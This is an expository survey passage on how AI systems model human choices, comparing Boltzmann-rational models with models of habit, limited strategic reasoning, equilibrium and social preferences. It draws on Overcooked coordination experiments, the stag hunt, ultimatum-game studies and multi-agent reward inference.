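The main test used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it, and both score 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

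Carroll and colleagues recorded games played by pairs of people recruited online. After removing incomplete games and very poor ones, they had 16 games in a kitchen called Cramped Room, 16 in Coordination Ring and 12 in Forced Coordination. Each lasted about three minutes, or 1,200 steps. Laidlaw and Dragan trained an imitation-learned model on one part of these games. They tested this model, the Boltzmann model, the policy distribution, and a policy trained to play as well as possible with a copy of itself on the rest.

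They scored the models by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the action the player took. Lower is better, and random guessing among six actions scores 1.79. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model and the self-play policy predicted real players no better than random guessing. The policy distribution with the transformer scored close to the imitation-learned model, although it had no data on human play beyond the current game. In some games a player returned to the same spot several times and made the same poor move each time. The policy distribution began to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also found that a Boltzmann-type model predicted people poorly in the building game Minecraft.

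A badly chosen β could have produced the Overcooked result. According to the paper's appendix, Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models because it was the lowest value at which the simulated players still scored well above zero. They did not fit it to people. At β = 0 the Boltzmann model is the same as random guessing, so a β fitted to the test games could not have done worse than random on them and would probably have done better. The claim that the model is no better than chance therefore applies to β = 10, not to Boltzmann models in general. With a much lower β, however, the model would describe cooks who hardly ever deliver a soup, unlike the real players. The model also cannot adapt to a player's habits during a game, whatever its β.

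The players also stood still on more than half of all steps, which a nearly optimal cook would have little reason to do. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those steps out, the Boltzmann model predicted more accurately than before, but still less accurately than the policy distribution and the imitation-learned model. The Boltzmann model therefore failed partly because it gave too little probability to pauses.

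A further comparison suggests that the policy distribution needs both the reward function and people's past actions. A version that learned from past actions but ignored reward seemed to do almost as well, but only because it kept predicting that players would stay put. It did badly on the steps where players moved. The reward function therefore helps to predict where people will go, and their past actions help to predict which mistakes they will repeat.

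Laidlaw and Dragan then trained AI partners to work with each human model. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, and approached those trained with the imitation-learned one. But the "human" in these tests was another imitation-learned model, trained on the test games, not a real person. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that simulated players of this kind cover only a narrow part of what real players do. Giving the AI partner a memory of the human's past actions made little difference, so the advantage of training with the policy distribution may not have come from adapting to habits during the game. Laidlaw and Dragan think that partners with memory may just be hard to train.

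### Could the habit be part of the reward function?

A defender of the Boltzmann model could reply that the observer has the wrong reward function, and that A may be worth more than 4 to a commuter who keeps taking it. Raising the value of A to 6 gives it a probability of 73% with β = 1, the same forecast as the policy distribution.

The step-by-step Boltzmann model can reproduce any fixed policy exactly if each action's reward is the logarithm of how often the person takes it, divided by β. Yu and colleagues prove a related result for two-player games: for any fixed human policy, some hidden reward function makes that policy part of an equilibrium. This result alone proves little, since a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, but they also use the idea in practice.

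In one kitchen of the cooking game that Yu and colleagues used, onion soup is the quicker way to score, but some people prefer to cook tomatoes. AI partners that had trained only with high-scoring players put onions into the tomato pot and ruined the soup. Yu and colleagues trained a partner with simulated players who had random hidden rewards for events such as picking up a tomato. When paired with a scripted player who only put tomatoes in the pot, this partner scored 278 points per game, while partners trained with the three rival methods scored at most 23. In a study with 60 volunteers, participants also preferred it as a teammate.

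A teammate only needs to predict what the other player will do, so it can safely treat a habit as a preference. A navigation system cannot, because if it values route A at 6, it will never suggest route B, even to a commuter who would be glad to save time. The system could also repeat the mistake in a new city if it reused the reward function there. If it had mistaken the commuter's habit of turning left at the bakery for a preference for scenery, it would favour scenic routes in the new city, even though the habit would not carry over.

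Treating a habit as a series of independent choices also makes the observer too confident. The observer who was unsure whether the commuter loved speed or scenery became 73% confident in scenery after one day on A. Under the Boltzmann model, this rises to 98% after four such days, because each day is treated as separate evidence. Under the policy distribution with β = 1 and α = 1, the observer is only 65% confident after the same four days, because they may reflect a single habit. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference for real people, but they did not test this.

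*Human irrationality* (2021) shows that assuming people are rational can leave an observer with worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour altogether, while a correct model of their irrationality can give the observer extra information. The correct model is hard to find because the same four days on A fit both a habit and a preference for A. To tell them apart, an observer would need other evidence, such as what the commuter does after learning that B is faster.

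### Relying on other people's habits

Consistency matters more when people act together. Carroll and colleagues point out that an opponent's mistake in a competitive game can only help a player who has planned for the worst, whereas a partner's mistake hurts both players. In their example, a machine passes up a safer option because it expects its partner to play perfectly and the pair to get a reward of 8. The partner makes a mistake, and the pair gets 1.

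Many shared tasks have no single best action for a partner to expect. The Coordination Ring kitchen is a loop around a central counter, and two cooks can circulate in either direction as long as they agree. If both directions are equally good, the Boltzmann model gives each 50%, even after a player has gone clockwise twenty times. The policy distribution with α = 1 would give clockwise 83% after four clockwise laps. People can get through a narrow kitchen or a busy doorway because they notice such regularities and rely on them.

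AI systems that practise only with copies of themselves also settle into habits that human partners may not share. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, Carroll and colleagues saw such systems keep moving in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that the convention an AI system learned from self-play worked well in only half of the situations in this kitchen where conventions mattered.

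People's habits can also change within a game. In Cramped Room, the self-play systems always took the same path to deliver a soup, even when a person was in the way, and people learned to move aside. The policy distribution represents each player as keeping one policy throughout, so early collisions would count as evidence of a lasting habit, and the model might still predict them after the person had learned to move aside.

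## Expecting what other people will do

Two cooks circling a counter in the same direction each guess where the other will go next. With a familiar partner, the guess can come from habit, but people also have to guess what strangers will do. When the value of an option depends on someone else's choice, a modeller cannot use the Boltzmann formula to predict what a person will do without specifying what that person expects the other to do.

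Game theorists often illustrate this with the stag hunt. Two hunters decide separately whether to go after a stag or a hare. It takes both of them to catch the stag, so choosing Stag pays 4 if the other hunter also chooses Stag and 0 if not. Choosing Hare pays 3 whatever the other hunter does. If a hunter expects the other to choose Stag with probability q, Stag is worth 4q on average, and the formula becomes

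P(Stag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(4q − 3)))

With β = 1, a hunter who expects the other to play Stag with probability 0.5 plays it 27% of the time, and one who expects it with probability 0.9 plays it 65% of the time. Across all possible beliefs, the predicted rate ranges from 5% to 73%.

As with the commuter who expected a jam, an observer who gets the belief wrong will also get the payoffs wrong. Suppose the observer knows that β is 1 and a hare is worth 3, and wants to estimate the value of a shared stag, which is actually 4. A hunter who expects their partner to play Stag with probability 0.9 will play it 65% of the time. If the observer assumes the hunter expected 0.5, the estimate will be 7.2, because 0.5 × 7.2 equals 0.9 × 4. If the hunter expected 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.9, the estimate will be 2.2. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the choices depend only on the product of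 the belief and the payoff.

### Equilibrium and levels of reasoning

Nash equilibrium is the traditional way to supply the belief. In a Nash equilibrium, every player makes the best possible choice given what the others do. The stag hunt has three: both hunters choose Stag, both choose Hare, or each chooses Stag with probability 0.75, which makes the two options equally good. *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) splits Nash equilibrium into two assumptions: players make no mistakes given their beliefs, and their beliefs are correct.

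Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, drops the assumption that players make no mistakes but keeps the assumption that their beliefs are correct. Each player makes a Boltzmann choice, called a quantal response, based on a belief about the others that matches what they do. In the stag hunt, putting q into the formula must therefore return q. One way to find this value is to start with a guess and keep putting the answer back into the formula. With β = 1, a guess of 50% gives 27%, then 13%, then 8%, and the answers settle at about 6%. In equilibrium, each hunter plays Stag about 6% of the time and expects the other to do the same.

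Level-k reasoning instead drops the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player makes the best choice against a level-0 player, a level-2 player against a level-1 player, and so on. In the stag hunt, a level-1 player expects 2 points from Stag and 3 from Hare, so they choose Hare, as does everyone at a higher level. Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, adds Boltzmann noise at every level above zero. If all players have β = 1, the predicted chances of choosing Stag at levels 1, 2 and 3 are 27%, 13% and 8%, the same as the successive answers above. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues point out in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025) that higher levels don't approach the equilibrium in every game.

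In a cognitive hierarchy, each player expects to meet a mixture of all the levels below their own. The usual version gives the levels a Poisson distribution with mean τ. With τ = 1.12, 33% of people are at level 0, 37% at level 1 and 20% at level 2. Without noise, everyone above level 0 again hunts hares. In the quantal version with β = 1, a level-2 player expects others to play Stag 38% of the time and plays it 18% of the time. The whole population plays Stag 32% of the time, and about half of that comes from level-0 players, who choose at random.

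Another model, noisy introspection, assumes that thinking about other people's thoughts gets harder with each step. A hunter might choose with β = 1, imagine the other hunter choosing with β = 0.5, imagine that hunter's picture of the first with β = 0.25, and so on. Far enough down the chain, everyone seems to choose at random, so the calculation always reaches a single answer, here 17%. In *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, Evans and Prokopenko (2021) develop a similar model in which a player's capacity for processing information shrinks with each step. One parameter sets the noise in choices and another sets how quickly the capacity shrinks. They report that both parameters rise when players of a repeated game learn to play a Nash equilibrium.

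| Model, with β = 1 | Stag expected from the other | Stag played |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 0 | no expectation | 50% |
| Quantal level-k, level 1 | 50% | 27% |
| Quantal level-k, level 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, level 2 | 38% | 18% |
| Noisy introspection | 35% | 17% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 6% | 6% |

### More than one equilibrium

With β = 5, the stag hunt has three quantal response equilibria, in which the hunters play Stag almost never, 83% of the time, or 99% of the time. The formula doesn't determine which of these the hunters will play. The number of equilibria rises from one to three once β passes about 3.6.

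The equilibrium at 83% is a tipping point. A hunter who expects Stag 80% of the time plays it 73% of the time. If the other hunter comes to expect 73%, he plays Stag only 41% of the time, and soon both are hunting hares. A hunter who expects 90% plays Stag 95% of the time, and both hunters' rates climb towards 99%. Two villages with the same tastes and the same β could therefore behave in opposite ways because their people expect different things of each other.

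Researchers have to add a rule for picking an equilibrium. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) follows the standard practice of starting from random play at β = 0 and tracing how the equilibrium moves as β rises. In the stag hunt, this path leads to the equilibrium where everyone hunts hares, so the rule would give the wrong prediction for a village that hunts stags.

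Because only the product of β and the payoffs matters, the number of equilibria also depends on the units of payment. A researcher who uses the same β for payoffs in dollars and in cents will get different predictions. Wright and Leyton-Brown converted all payoffs in their data to cents for this reason.

### Do people hold correct beliefs?

Goeree and Louis quote a behavioural economist who said, "I like the Q and the R but not the E." They argue that it makes little sense to assume that people make mistakes in choosing but none in forecasting. Even for the stag hunt, a calculator can only approximate the solution of the equilibrium equation, yet the model assumes that every player knows it and that all players hold the same belief.

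To test this, they ran an experiment with five versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. They chose the payoffs so that Nash equilibrium, several versions of quantal response equilibrium and level-k each made the same prediction for all five versions. People's choices and reported beliefs nevertheless differed substantially between versions. The beliefs also varied from person to person and didn't match what the other players did.

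Their alternative, M equilibrium, replaces exact numbers with rankings. Players choose an option more often if they expect a higher payoff from it. Their beliefs can be wrong, as long as they rank the options in the same order as correct beliefs would. The stag hunt has two M equilibria. In one, people play Stag at most half the time and may expect others to play it any share of the time up to 75%. In the other, both the choices and the beliefs lie between 75% and 100%. Hunters who all expect others to play Stag 50% of the time, and play it 27% of the time themselves, fit the first equilibrium, although they aren't in a quantal response equilibrium at β = 1.

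The drawback of M equilibrium is that its predictions are vague. In this game, it rules out only populations that play Stag between 50% and 75% of the time. *S Equilibrium* (2023) criticises M equilibrium for allowing unrealistically large sets of choices even in simple games. The paper also considers M equilibrium's condition on beliefs too strict, because people have to rank even the inferior options correctly. A ranking of a driver's options would be of little use to a machine that needs to know how likely the driver is to pull out.

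### Comparing the models on ten datasets

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared these models on data from ten earlier studies, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. In every game, people chose at the same time as their opponent and played only once. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the games and measured the probability it assigned to people's choices in the rest.

In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose. The researchers therefore added a chance of random play to Nash equilibrium, but it still predicted worse than all the behavioural models on eight of the ten datasets. Quantal response equilibrium predicted better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy on some datasets and worse on others, including the combined one. Quantal level-k, which has both noisy choices and limited reasoning, predicted best overall.

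Boltzmann noise and limited reasoning each improve predictions, and neither can replace the other. In the combined data, a cognitive hierarchy with no noise in its choices gave the held-out choices about 10⁹⁰ times the probability that random guessing gave them. The ratio was about 10⁸⁷ for a noisy model with only one level of reasoning, and about 10¹¹⁰ for a quantal cognitive hierarchy, which has both ingredients and only two parameters. These ratios are so large because they multiply small advantages over many choices.

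The fitted parameters were less reassuring. Quantal level-k classified 32% of people as level 0, meaning that they choose at random. Its level-2 players also assumed that level-1 players had a β of 0.05, when the fitted value was 0.16. People may really underestimate how rational others are. But the low assumed β could also stand in for an expectation of meeting both level-0 and level-1 opponents, as in a cognitive hierarchy.

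Few people would randomly pick an option that obviously gives everyone a low payoff. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) therefore replaced random choice at level 0 with simple rules that don't involve predicting the opponent, such as picking the option with the highest possible payoff, the best guaranteed payoff or the largest combined payoff. They recommended a weighted mixture of such rules with four weights to estimate, and it improved every level-based model they tried.

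In the stag hunt, Stag offers the highest possible payoff and the largest combined payoff, while Hare offers the best guaranteed payoff. If level-0 players, who don't think about others at all, choose Stag 80% of the time instead of 50%, a level-1 player with β = 1 chooses it 55% of the time instead of 27%. A modeller's assumption about level-0 players can therefore change the predictions for higher-level players.

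### Two thousand games

Zhu and colleagues collected a much larger dataset. They generated 1,208 two-player games with two options each and showed each one from both players' sides, which gave 2,416 versions. They recruited people online in the United States, and the 4,673 who finished made 93,460 choices. Each person played about twenty games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback until the end. One randomly selected game determined a bonus of up to 50 cents.

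The researchers measured each model's completeness, which compares it with random guessing and with a neural network trained on the same kind of data:

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the network)

If random guessing had an error of 100 and the network an error of 20, a model with an error of 36 would be 80% complete. A score of 100% means that a model predicts as well as the network, not that it predicts every choice correctly. The network could itself be missing something.

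Nash equilibrium was 22% complete. A level-1 model with Boltzmann noise and risk aversion was 82% complete, even though it used the same parameters for every game and every person. The researchers then let a neural network set some of the parameters from the payoffs of each game. A level-2 model reached 96% when both the player's own β and the β the player attributed to the opponent could vary between games. Letting the mix of reasoning levels vary as well raised this to 97%.

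Varying the player's own β mattered more than varying the β attributed to the opponent. Players' own fitted β averaged 9.3, while the β attributed to their opponents averaged 1.1. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates, people also expect others to respond to payoffs much less reliably than they do.

To find out what makes β vary, Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the games that predicted it and combined them into a complexity index. Games scored as more complex if, for example, finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, or if each option was better in some ways and worse in others. The spread of the payoffs and inequality between the players also contributed. In more complex games, people's choices responded less strongly to differences in expected payoff.

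The researchers then tested the index on 500 new games with about a thousand new people. People took longer over games with higher complexity scores (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure they had chosen well (0.24). The index seems to capture some real difficulty, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's uncertainty. Inequality might also change people's choices because they care about fairness, and this would appear as noise in a model that counts only a player's own payoffs.

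These results give the Boltzmann model considerable support. Every model that came close to the neural network uses the exponential formula, and a simple version with one fixed β was already 82% complete. That is a strong result for a model with so few parameters and such a crude assumption about beliefs, since a level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random.

But the results are evidence against two assumptions that often accompany the formula: that β is the same in every situation, and that people correctly predict what others will do. The 97% also needs careful interpretation, because a model that sets β separately for each game is very flexible. When there are only two options, some positive β will reproduce any choice frequency exactly, provided that people choose the option with the higher expected value more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by testing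 the model on games that the network hadn't seen, so β must vary in a predictable way. Much of the information about how it varies is in the network rather than the Boltzmann formula.

The experiment also leaves out much of what happens when people deal with each other. The players were strangers who met once, saw all the payoffs as numbers and learned nothing about what their opponents did. With feedback, the hunters might learn each other's habits and settle on Stag or Hare. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in real life, outcomes and other people's intentions and strategies can be unclear.

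### Inferring what several players want

Inferring rewards is harder when the people being observed are responding to each other. Economists often avoid modelling beliefs by assuming that players correctly expect how often others will choose each action. In a group of level-1 hunters with β = 1, everyone plays Stag 27% of the time but expects the others to play it 50% of the time. An economist who assumes that they expect 27% will conclude that a stag is worth 7.4 points, when it is actually worth 4.

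Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, measured such errors with real players. People recruited online played 24 games with three options each and saw only the final payoffs. The researchers rewrote each payoff as some units of an imaginary good plus a sum of money. For example, if the good was worth 5 points a unit, a payoff of 60 could become 8 units plus 20 points. They then tried to recover the value per unit from the choices, the units and the money. The table shows the average error as a share of the true value.

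| Assumed model | True value 5 | True value 20 | True value 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Quantal response equilibrium plus random players | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | 193% | 12% | 8% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, rule-based level 0 | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Assuming Nash equilibrium could make the estimate more than ten times too large. Quantal response equilibrium did much better than the stag-hunt example suggests, perhaps because the 24 games put people in varied situations. The most accurate estimates came from a quantal cognitive hierarchy whose level-0 players followed simple rules like those in Wright and Leyton-Brown's 2016 paper. Adding people who choose at random, and who Chui and colleagues note reveal nothing about what they value, sometimes made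 the estimates much worse.

The sums of money also fixed the scale of the payoffs, because their value was known. This let the researchers estimate β and the value of the good together. Without the sums, the estimates were wrong by up to a factor of ten.

More data of the same kind cannot always solve the problem. If hunters expect their partners to choose Stag half the time, a stag worth 4 with a partner's help and 0 without it leads to the same choices as a stag worth 2 either way. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study this problem for firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter a market, and show that observers need to see the same player facing rivals who behave differently. In the hunters' case, observing two groups known to expect Stag with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 would be enough to work out both payoffs.

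The rivals' behaviour also has to differ enough between the two groups for the estimate to be accurate. Suppose one group expected its rivals to play Stag with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.51. If the observer's measurement of how often one group plays Stag was off by one percentage point, the estimated difference in payoff between hunting with a partner and hunting alone would be off by about 5 points, when the true difference is only 4. With expectations of 0.5 and 0.9, the same error would change the estimate by about 0.1 points.

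Liu and Lin illustrate the difficulty using data on American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 cases they examined, each covering one route in one quarter of a year. The data therefore contain little evidence of what American does when it expects Southwest to stay away. Even for their most favourable estimate of how Southwest's presence affects American's payoffs, they would need about 35 times as much information to reduce the uncertainty to the range of the observed behaviour.

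When firms plan ahead, a choice can reflect either current profit or the future position it creates, and observing different rivals doesn't separate the two. If nothing restricts how payoffs can depend on the rival, the observer also needs to see the firm in settings where its actions affect the future differently.

### Inferring levels of reasoning from driving

In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) try to infer both what people want and how they reason about each other. Their method uses quantal level-k and treats each person's level as unknown. It starts with equal probabilities for all levels and updates them by Bayes' rule after every action. For instance, an observer who thinks a hunter is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 2 would become 68% confident in level 1 after seeing the hunter choose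 Stag once, if β = 1. The method then adjusts all players' reward functions to make the observed behaviour more probable, and repeats both steps.

Tian and colleagues applied their method, which infers each driver's level of reasoning, to recordings of real drivers, including some who had to merge into another driver's lane. Earlier methods fixed in advance which driver led and which followed. If a driver labelled as the follower pulls out because they expect the other to brake, such a method could wrongly infer that they don't mind risking a collision. The researchers found that inferring the levels explained and reproduced the drivers' behaviour better than fixing the roles.

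Their method assumes that each driver's level stays the same throughout an encounter. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of this kind of research, Bergerson (2021) notes that the levels inferred from the driving data fluctuated while the drivers were settling who would go first, which suggests that the assumption is false. The tests also involved only two players at a time.

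Inference is easier in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. With Boltzmann noise, such games have only one quantal response equilibrium, so there is no need to work out which one the players are in. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) uses this to find all the reward functions consistent with the observed play, and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers the players' rationality along with their rewards. Both methods assume that the players have reached equilibrium. Experiments by Goeree and Louis and by Zhu and colleagues give reason to doubt this when people are new to a game. Many situations where a machine would help people, such as sharing a kitchen, are also closer to the stag hunt than to these games.

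### Estimating a partner's rationality during play

A machine that acts alongside someone can also estimate that person's β during the interaction. Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, built a system called Albatross to do this. They trained one network to play approximate quantal response equilibria for a range of β values, then trained a second to respond well to partners who play like the first. During a game, Albatross picks the β that makes the partner's actions so far most probable and plays the second network's response to a partner with that β.

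In one Overcooked kitchen, the partner stands closer to the serving area. If the partner's estimated β is high, Albatross lets the partner deliver the finished soup and starts another. If it is low, Albatross fetches a dish and delivers the soup itself. The researchers paired Albatross with an imitation-learned model of human players in five kitchens. On average, it scored 37.6% more than the best earlier method, although it didn't come first in the kitchen where each player depends most on the other.

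Small errors in estimating the partner's rationality made little difference to the score, but large overestimates lowered it. Ghosal and colleagues similarly found that, in reward inference, assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a β. Albatross also coped with partners that break the Boltzmann assumption. It did about as well as Yu and colleagues' method or better in five of six pairings of kitchens and scripted partners, such as one that kept putting dishes everywhere.

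These results seem to conflict with Laidlaw and Dragan's finding that a Boltzmann model predicted real Overcooked players no better than chance, but their model used a fixed β of 10, while Albatross adjusts β to each partner. Albatross also doesn't need to predict every move well, because even a rough idea of how much to rely on a partner can improve teamwork. However, its partners in these tests were imitation-learned or scripted, not real people, so it remains unclear how well the method would work with humans. Its estimate of β also takes 20 to 30 steps to settle, too long for a brief encounter at a junction.

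Mahlau and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a person's rationality. The stag hunt shows one way this could go wrong. Albatross estimates a partner's rationality relative to the particular equilibrium that its first network has learned. If everyone hunted hares in that equilibrium, a partner who always chose Stag would seem to forgo 3 points every time, and the best-fitting β would be zero, which means random play. Albatross would respond by hunting hares, earning 3 while the partner earned nothing. But the partner might be perfectly rational and expect Albatross to choose Stag too, which would have earned them 4 each.

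## Caring about other people and following norms

To predict how people treat each other, a modeller also has to know what they want for each other. Someone may hold a door open to spare a stranger the effort, to return a favour, or because people are supposed to hold doors. Economists call a concern for other people's outcomes, or for how outcomes are shared, a social preference. Reciprocity means responding to other people's intentions, repaying kindness with kindness and harm with harm. A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow partly because others follow it and expect them to. All three motives can produce the same act, but they lead to different behaviour once the situation changes.

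### Refusing free money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say 10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money and receives an offer of 2 values accepting at 2 and refusing at 0, so the Boltzmann formula gives

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(2β))

The predicted probability of refusal is 50% when β = 0, 12% when β = 1, and lower for larger values. Refusal is never more likely than acceptance when β is zero or more. Yet in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt (2006) review, responders refused an offer of 2 out of 10 in 56% of cases.

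Noise explains refusals poorly even when fewer than half of responders refuse. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), proposers chose between offering 2 and offering 5, an equal split. Of 45 responders, 20 refused the 2 and none refused the equal split. A selfish responder with β = 0.11 would refuse the 2 that often, but would also refuse the equal split 36% of the time.

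Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, explain such refusals by a dislike of inequality. For two people, their utility function is

U = own − d · max(other − own, 0) − g · max(own − other, 0)

where "own" and "other" are the two payoffs, d is the weight on having less than the other person, and g is the weight on having more. They assume that d is at least as large as g. With d = 0.5, accepting 2 out of 10 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, while refusing is still worth 0. At β = 1 the responder now refuses 73% of the time, and refuses an equal split less than 1% of the time.

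The same term helps explain why proposers are so generous. In the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, 60–80% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the money, and only about 3% were below 20%. The pattern held in Indonesia even when the sum was worth three months' income. Without noise, a responder with d = 0.5 refuses any share below a quarter, so a proposer who cares only about money and expects such a responder will offer at least that much.

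### Putting other people in the reward function

A defender of the Boltzmann model can accept all of this, because the formula doesn't require people to be selfish. A reward function can include other people's payoffs as well as one's own. On this view, the ultimatum game reveals a problem with the reward function but not with the rule for choosing. The calculation above supports this view, since adding just one number raised the predicted refusal rate from 12% to 73%.

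The modeller still has to find the right extra term, and people differ in what they care about. In one experiment, each participant chose how to divide money between themselves and two others, who could get 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. The participant always got 4, so a selfish Boltzmann chooser would pick each option a third of the time. Fehr and Schmidt report in their review that 56% of economics and business students chose the option with the largest total, and 26% chose the most equal one. Among other participants, the figures were 28% and 51%.

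Behaviour can also hide social preferences. In a market version of the ultimatum game, nine proposers competed to make the best offer to one responder. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting almost all of the money. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens whatever weights people put on inequality, because no single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome and each would rather win than lose. An observer who saw only this market could not tell fair-minded people from selfish ones.

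### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk and colleagues tested whether only payoffs matter. They ran four versions of the game, and in each the proposer could offer either 2 out of 10 or one fixed alternative. Responders decided in advance how they would answer each offer. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* (Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad, 2005) gives the full counts.

| Alternative open to the proposer | Responders who refused 2 out of 10 |
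| --- | --- |
| Offer 5 | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| Offer 8 | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Offer 2 (no real choice) | 8 of 45 (18%) |
| Offer 0 | 4 of 45 (9%) |

Accepting gives the responder 2 and the proposer 8 in every row, and refusing gives both of them nothing. A reward function that scores only payoffs therefore predicts the same refusal rate in all four versions, whatever its weights and the value of β. Its best fit is the average rate, 24%. Responders evidently cared whether the proposer had passed up a fairer offer. But some also refused when the proposer had no choice, and Falk and colleagues conclude that a model must include both intentions and the distribution of payoffs to fit the data.

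Another test is weaker evidence that intentions matter than it seems. In this version, refusing an offer of 2 took 2 from each player instead of wiping out both payoffs, so the gap between them stayed the same. The refusal rate fell from 56% to 19%. Fehr and Schmidt attribute the remaining refusals to a taste for punishment, because someone who only dislikes inequality would gain nothing by refusing. But that argument leaves out noise, and a Boltzmann responder with d = 0.39 and β = 0.73 would produce both refusal rates without caring about intentions. No values of d and β can explain the experiment with different alternatives unless intentions matter.

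Responders also consider what the proposer knows. In another experiment in the review, players divided 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. Responders refused unequal divisions of the money much more often if they knew the proposer was aware of the difference in value.

Evidence that people reward good intentions is more mixed. In one study that Fehr and Schmidt describe, two-thirds of people returned a kindness when the other player had chosen it, but only one-third did when the other player had been forced into it. In another, people were no more generous after a deliberate kindness than when the first player had no chance to be kind. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that concerns about equality and the total payoff explain most kind behaviour better than intentions do.

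A defender of the Boltzmann model can reply to the experiment with different alternatives that a reward function scores states as well as actions, so the state can include what the proposer could have offered. Cox and colleagues do something similar. In the simplest form of their model, a person's utility is m + θy, where m is their own payoff, y is the other person's, and θ is an emotional state. Generous treatment raises θ and unkind treatment lowers it, possibly below zero, in which case the person enjoys seeing the other lose. The noise in this model comes from differences in θ between people rather than from Boltzmann choice.

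Cox and colleagues' fitted model matches the refusal rates almost exactly, accounting for 359 of the 360 decisions. This is limited evidence for the model, because it has eight parameters, including a separate reference point for each version of the game, and was fitted to only eight refusal rates. It is more informative that the fit became much worse when they removed the effect of how the proposer had treated the responder (p < 0.0001).

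### When utility depends on beliefs

Judging a person's intention can require knowing what they believed. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between a boxing match and the ballet without being able to talk, and Ben goes to the boxing. He was trying to join Ann if he thought she would be there, but to avoid her if he thought she would be at the ballet. Ann may respond differently in the two cases, even though Ben took the same action and had the same alternatives.

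Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, built a model of reciprocity that includes such beliefs. A player's utility is

U = π + K · (1 + k)

Here π is the player's own material payoff, k is how kind the player is being to the other, and K is how kind the player believes the other is being in return. In simple games, a player's kindness is the payoff they give the other minus the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given, with the result divided by the difference between the most and the least. To work out K, a player needs beliefs about what the other will do and what the other expects. Being kind adds to utility when K is positive, and being unkind adds to it when K is negative.

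Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each gains 0.4. If neither helps, each gains 0.1. If only one helps, the helper gains nothing and the other gains 0.6. Helping counts as a kindness of 0.5 and not helping as −0.5. A neighbour who expects help gets a utility of 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.15 from helping and 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85 from not helping. One who expects no help gets −0.75 from helping and −0.15 from not helping. With β = 5, the formula predicts that a neighbour who expects help will help 82% of the time, and one who doesn't will help 5% of the time.

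If all the material payoffs were ten times larger, even a neighbour who expected help would get more utility from not helping. Rabin shows more generally that fairness matters most when little is at stake, and that the usual Nash equilibria return when the stakes are large.

Promises can also change behaviour through beliefs. In an experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, players who could send a message before the game often promised to repay the other player's trust, and those who promised were more likely to repay it. The researchers who ran the experiment explain this by the guilt people feel when they give someone less than that person expected. Under this theory, giving a friend 5 can feel fine if the friend expected 5 and bad if they expected 10.

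So the exponential formula still works, because it can turn Rabin's utilities into probabilities once the beliefs are known. But the utilities no longer come from a reward function over states and actions, since the same action in the same situation can be worth different amounts depending on those beliefs. A modeller could add the beliefs to the state, but an observer can't see what Ann thinks Ben expected. Rabin's model also usually has several equilibria, so the neighbours could settle into always helping or never helping. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged in 1999 that intentions matter, but left them out of their model because theories that include them are much harder to apply.

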